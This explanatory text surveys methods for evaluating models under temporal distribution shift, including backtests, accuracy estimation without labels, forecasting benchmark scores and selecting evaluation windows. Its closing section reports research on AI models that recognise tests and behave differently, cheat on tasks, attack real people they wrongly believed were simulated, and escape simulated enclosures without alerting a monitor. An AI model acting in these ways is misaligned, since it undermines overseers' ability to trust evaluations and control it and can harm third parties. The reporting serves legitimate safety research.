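The study by Baines and colleagues shows how easily a change of motive can go unnoticed. In ordinary conversation, the GLM version that had switched to pursuing profit knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the version that still followed it. The researchers warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies. The setting is also much simpler than most real uses.

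## Measuring performance when the future differs from the past

Talking to the model that had switched to pursuing profit would not have exposed the change. Developers face a similar difficulty when they choose an extrapolation policy, because they have to choose using past data and only future data will show whether they chose well.

### Random splits, time splits and backtests

Developers usually pick held-out examples at random, which makes them exchangeable with the training examples. The held-out error is then a fair estimate of the error on new cases from the same mixture of dates, but a deployed system receives only later cases.

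Suppose that at the start of each year, someone randomly sets a coin's probability of showing 1 to either 0.2 or 0.8 for that year. A developer has ten years of daily outcomes and trains a model that receives the year as an input. If the test days are a random tenth of all the days, the training data include hundreds of other days from each of the same years. The model learns which outcome is more likely in each year, so it errs 20% of the time. The data contain no information about year eleven, so the model's expected error for that year is 50% whatever it predicts.

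In a split by time, the developer trains on the first nine years and tests on the tenth, which matches how the model will be used. But the test covers only one new year, so the test error will be about 20% or about 80%, depending on luck. Backtesting, a practice from finance, repeats the split at many cut-off dates. The developer trains on year one and tests on year two, then trains on years one and two and tests on year three, and so on. The average of the nine results has an expected value of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation is this large, despite the 3,285 test days, because those days come from only nine new years.

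In a valid backtest, each model uses only the data, tuning settings, pretrained components and labels that were available at its cut-off date. A lender that waits two years to learn who has defaulted must therefore leave a two-year gap between its training loans and its test loans. If a developer tries many policies on one backtest, the best policy's score will be too optimistic, as with any reused test set.

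Thomas and colleagues describe how random mixing removed a difference between the training and test data in a benchmark. In an early competition on handwritten digits, Census workers had written the training examples and high-school students had written the test examples. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out digits from the Census workers did much worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later created MNIST by putting both groups in both the training and test sets, with no writer in more than one set. MNIST is a better test of learning from a single source, but it does not measure how well a system performs on digits from a new group of writers.

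### What unlabelled data leave open

After deployment, labels for new inputs may take months to arrive, so developers would like to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible without assumptions about how the data have shifted.

For example, suppose a classifier classifies patients as ill whenever their X-ray shows a shadow. In the old data, 26% of patients have a shadow, and the classifier's error rate is 10%. In the new data, 50% have a shadow, and there are no labels. The table shows two explanations for the increase, per 1,000 patients.

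| | Shadow, ill | Shadow, healthy | No shadow, ill | No shadow, healthy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 180 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 10% |
| New data, covariate shift | 346 | 154 | 14 | 486 | 17% |
| New data, label shift | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 10% |

Under covariate shift, a patient with a shadow on the X-ray is as likely to be ill as before, but more healthy people now have shadows, so the classifier makes more mistakes. Under label shift, an epidemic has made half the patients ill, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray, so the error rate stays at 10%. The new X-rays are identical in both cases, so any method that estimates the error rate correctly from them in one case must get it wrong in the other. If the developer also allows for concept drift, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

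Garg and colleagues prove that a developer can work out the accuracy of every possible classifier only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine P(y|x) in the new data. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best classifier. Intuitively, someone who could measure every classifier's accuracy could pick the best one.

A few labels can show which explanation is correct if they come from the right patients. The developer would need to label about 400 random patients to reliably distinguish an error rate of 17% from one of 10%. But the two explanations differ more on patients with shadows, of whom 69% are ill under one explanation and 90% under the other. About 75 labels from that group would be enough.

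When no labels are available, Garg and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy with average thresholded confidence. If a classifier is right on 90% of held-out cases from the old data, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is the estimated accuracy. On natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, these estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points for earlier methods. They were off by 7 to 18 points when the test pictures showed subtypes missing from the training data.

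The method assumes that the confidence level that separated right answers from wrong ones in the past still separates them. This assumption fits Kang and colleagues' finding that networks usually become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but it fails when a network is confidently wrong.

### How quickly a test score goes out of date

Old labels are usually easier to get than new ones, so it's useful to know how long a test score remains informative. Thomas and colleagues first measured how much text itself changes, using three collections of web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Between 2013 and the end of each collection, documents became longer and more repetitive. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. So did the documents' average meaning, which they measured with a neural network that turns text into numbers. The change in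 average meaning within one collection was as large as the difference between two of the collections in 2013.

Some of the shift came from how the data were gathered. In 2017, Common Crawl expanded its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. AI-written text probably contributed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the trends had begun years earlier. These changes help explain why the models trained on single years did best on neighbouring years.

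In their evaluation experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only the date of the test data. They tested 13 open-weight language models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, then tested six of them again with written reasoning switched on, for a total of 19 configurations. The 12 datasets covered medicine, finance, law, patents, software flaws and other subjects, with dates from 1999 to 2025.

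Across 19 models, the latest year's score predicted the next year's better than any other single year's score did. Prediction errors grew steadily as the scores became older, and large errors grew the most. In a smaller test, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about recent news than on questions about older news, but worse at matching citations in recent scientific papers than in older ones. Because scores changed with the date in both cases, an average over all years would be a poor guide to the next year.

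Thomas and colleagues then compared several ways of forecasting a model's next score from its earlier ones. The standard practice of pooling all the test data amounts to predicting the historical average. Persistence predicts that the latest score will repeat, while exponential smoothing averages past scores with less weight on older ones. Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained to forecast many kinds of time series. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

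| Forecast | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Trend that gradually flattens | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Persistence reduced the error by 35% for yearly scores and 20% for monthly scores. Only Chronos-2 beat it on yearly scores, and only slightly, but all five of the more elaborate forecasts beat it on monthly scores, probably because monthly scores are noisier. One of the medical datasets has 10,000 examples a year but only about 740 usable ones a month. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is 0.5 points for a yearly score and 1.8 points for a monthly one. Persistence copies that noise into its forecast, whereas the other methods average some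 of it out.

Old test questions may also mislead because models have memorised them. Thomas and colleagues checked this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. Persistence reduced the error by 45% on the full collection and by 39% on problems published after each model's training data ended. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the benefit of using recent scores.

Forecasting scores still assumes that something about the change is regular. No method in the table could have predicted from the alternating rule's past scores that the coin was about to stop alternating. But forecasting scores assumes less than the forecasting methods for training do, because a developer has to predict only one number per model. The experiments tested forecasts only one year or one month ahead, so they don't show how well these work over longer periods.

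### Using forecasts to choose a model

Better forecasts can help a developer choose between models whose ranking changes over time. The clearest case was sorting preprints by subject. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical average in all 11 test years, but Qwen3-32B with written reasoning performed best in ten of them. Llama's average stayed higher because the averages included scores from before Qwen3 took the lead.

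Across all the datasets, forecasting yearly scores with persistence or Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than using the historical average did. It also roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two percentage points of accuracy.

Persistence forecast monthly scores more accurately than the historical average, but its forecasts were worse for choosing models. Thomas and colleagues explain this by separating out the part of each error that all 19 models share. If next month's questions are harder, every model's score may fall by five points, and predicting that drop makes the forecasts more accurate without changing the ranking. Once they removed the shared part, persistence's advantage in monthly error fell from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%. A developer choosing a model should therefore judge forecasts by how well they predict the differences between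 models.

The same approach can compare extrapolation policies. Thomas and colleagues trained some models on all past text and others only on the last five years. Test results from the latest year correctly predicted which would do better the following year in 97% of cases. On general web text, five-year-old test results were right only 51% of the time, close to chance. On biomedical papers and preprints, the age of the results made little difference.

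### Selection when the rate of change is unknown

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proposes a way to decide how many old labels to use when a developer has many of them but only a few recent ones. The trade-off is the same as in Mazzetto and Upfal's method for choosing training data, but the calculation is simpler because it involves the loss of one given model instead of a whole hypothesis class.

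Let μ(k) be the model's average loss over the latest k periods, and let ψ(k) be a margin for sampling noise. The method estimates how much drift a window contains by comparing it with every shorter window:

φ(k) = the largest value of |μ(k) − μ(i)| − ψ(k) − ψ(i) for any i ≤ k, or 0 if that is negative.

It then chooses the window with the smallest φ(k) + ψ(k). Suppose a developer labels 100 cases a month, considers three windows and, for simplicity, sets the noise margin at two standard errors.

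| Window | Error rate | Noise margin ψ | Estimated drift φ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 4 months | 19% | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 16 months | 9% | 1.4 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Noise could easily explain the one-point difference between the first two windows, but it can't explain the ten-point difference between the second and third, because the margins for those two windows add up to only 5.3 points. The method therefore uses four months and estimates an error rate of 19%. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of such an estimate is within a logarithmic factor of the limit for the best window.

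To compare two models, a developer can apply the same method to the difference between their losses on each case, which cancels out the difficulty that both models share. Suppose each model errs on 20% of the same 100 cases, but only 4% of the cases are ones where one model errs and the other doesn't. The standard error of the difference is 2 points, compared with 5.7 points if the developer had tested each model on a separate set of 100 cases. The difference may also drift more slowly than either error rate, which would let the developer use a longer window.

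With more than two candidates, the method runs a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison advances to the next round. Eight models need seven comparisons in three rounds. The tournament's guarantee applies when the models predict a bounded number and are judged by squared error. It also assumes that P(x) stays the same, so it allows concept drift but not covariate shift.

Han and colleagues tested the tournament on two real datasets. In the first, the candidates estimated the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that were about deep learning, which changed slowly. In the second, they predicted the prices of 211,432 apartments sold in Dubai over 16 years, during which prices sometimes changed abruptly. The table compares the tournament with selection over fixed windows. Lower numbers are better, but the two rows use different scales.

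| Data | Tournament | 1 period | 4 periods | 16 periods | 64 periods | 256 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartments | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The tournament came close to the best fixed window for apartments and was moderately worse than the best one for preprints. It avoided the large errors of the shortest window on preprints and of the longest windows on apartments. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, but a developer could not have known that in advance.

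The method estimates a model's current error, so using the result to choose a model for next year assumes that current performance will persist. Han and colleagues leave using trends and seasonal patterns to future work.

### Forecasting the results of decisions

Evaluation is harder when a system makes decisions, because the records show only the outcomes of the decisions actually made. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) estimates how a new decision rule would have done in each past period and then extends those estimates into the future.

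The first step in estimating how a new rule will perform is to reweight the records collected under the old one. Suppose a shop has been recommending product A or B with equal probability, and a new rule would recommend A 90% of the time. Each sale after a recommendation of A then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each sale after a recommendation of B counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. With enough records, the weighted average is close to what the new rule would have earned. This works only if the old rule had some chance of choosing every action that the new rule might choose.

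Next, they fit a curve to the estimates for successive periods and extend it. In this example, customers are gradually moving from B to A.

| Sales per recommendation | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average | Forecast for month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that recommends A 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Rule that recommends B 90% of the time | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

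The rule that mostly recommends B has the better average, while the one that mostly recommends A has the better forecast. When a straight line fitted to three months of results is used to predict the fourth, the three months get weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Because the first weight is negative, poor results in month 1 raise the forecast. Chandak and colleagues likewise found that making a rule do worse on some of the old data could help it do better in the future.

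Extending a trend also magnifies noise. If each month's estimate has the same independent error, the forecast's standard error is about 2.6 times that of the three-month average. Rare actions increase the noise further because a few records then get very large weights.

Chandak and colleagues don't need a model of why the environment changes, but they assume that the performance of any decision rule changes smoothly over time. A sudden change in customers' tastes would break this assumption. They also assume that past decisions don't cause the changes, which rules out cases like the lender and the Oxford shoes.

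### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system handles a case the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Some AI models now check for signs that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it finds such signs, its test results may not apply to ordinary use, even if the tasks and all other conditions are the same.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes some of the results. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

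A model can detect that it is being tested without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to distinguish detecting a test from acting on it by examining the model's internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer can't use the 43% figure to correct a test score.

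In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative.

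Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar real use. All six behaved safely less often in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

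The two findings are compatible, because the line peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. Test scores can therefore be too low as well as too high.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important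 evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

Developers can monitor systems in use instead of relying on tests, but AISI's results suggest that this is also becoming harder. AISI told models to escape from the weakest of its simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

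Developers can also measure the gap between tests and use, as OpenAI has begun to do, and correct later test scores for it. This correction assumes the gap will stay about the same in the next model. In peralice's experiment, one line of text changed the cheating rate by 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 points in Fable 5.2, so a correction based on the older model would have missed most of the effect in the newer one.
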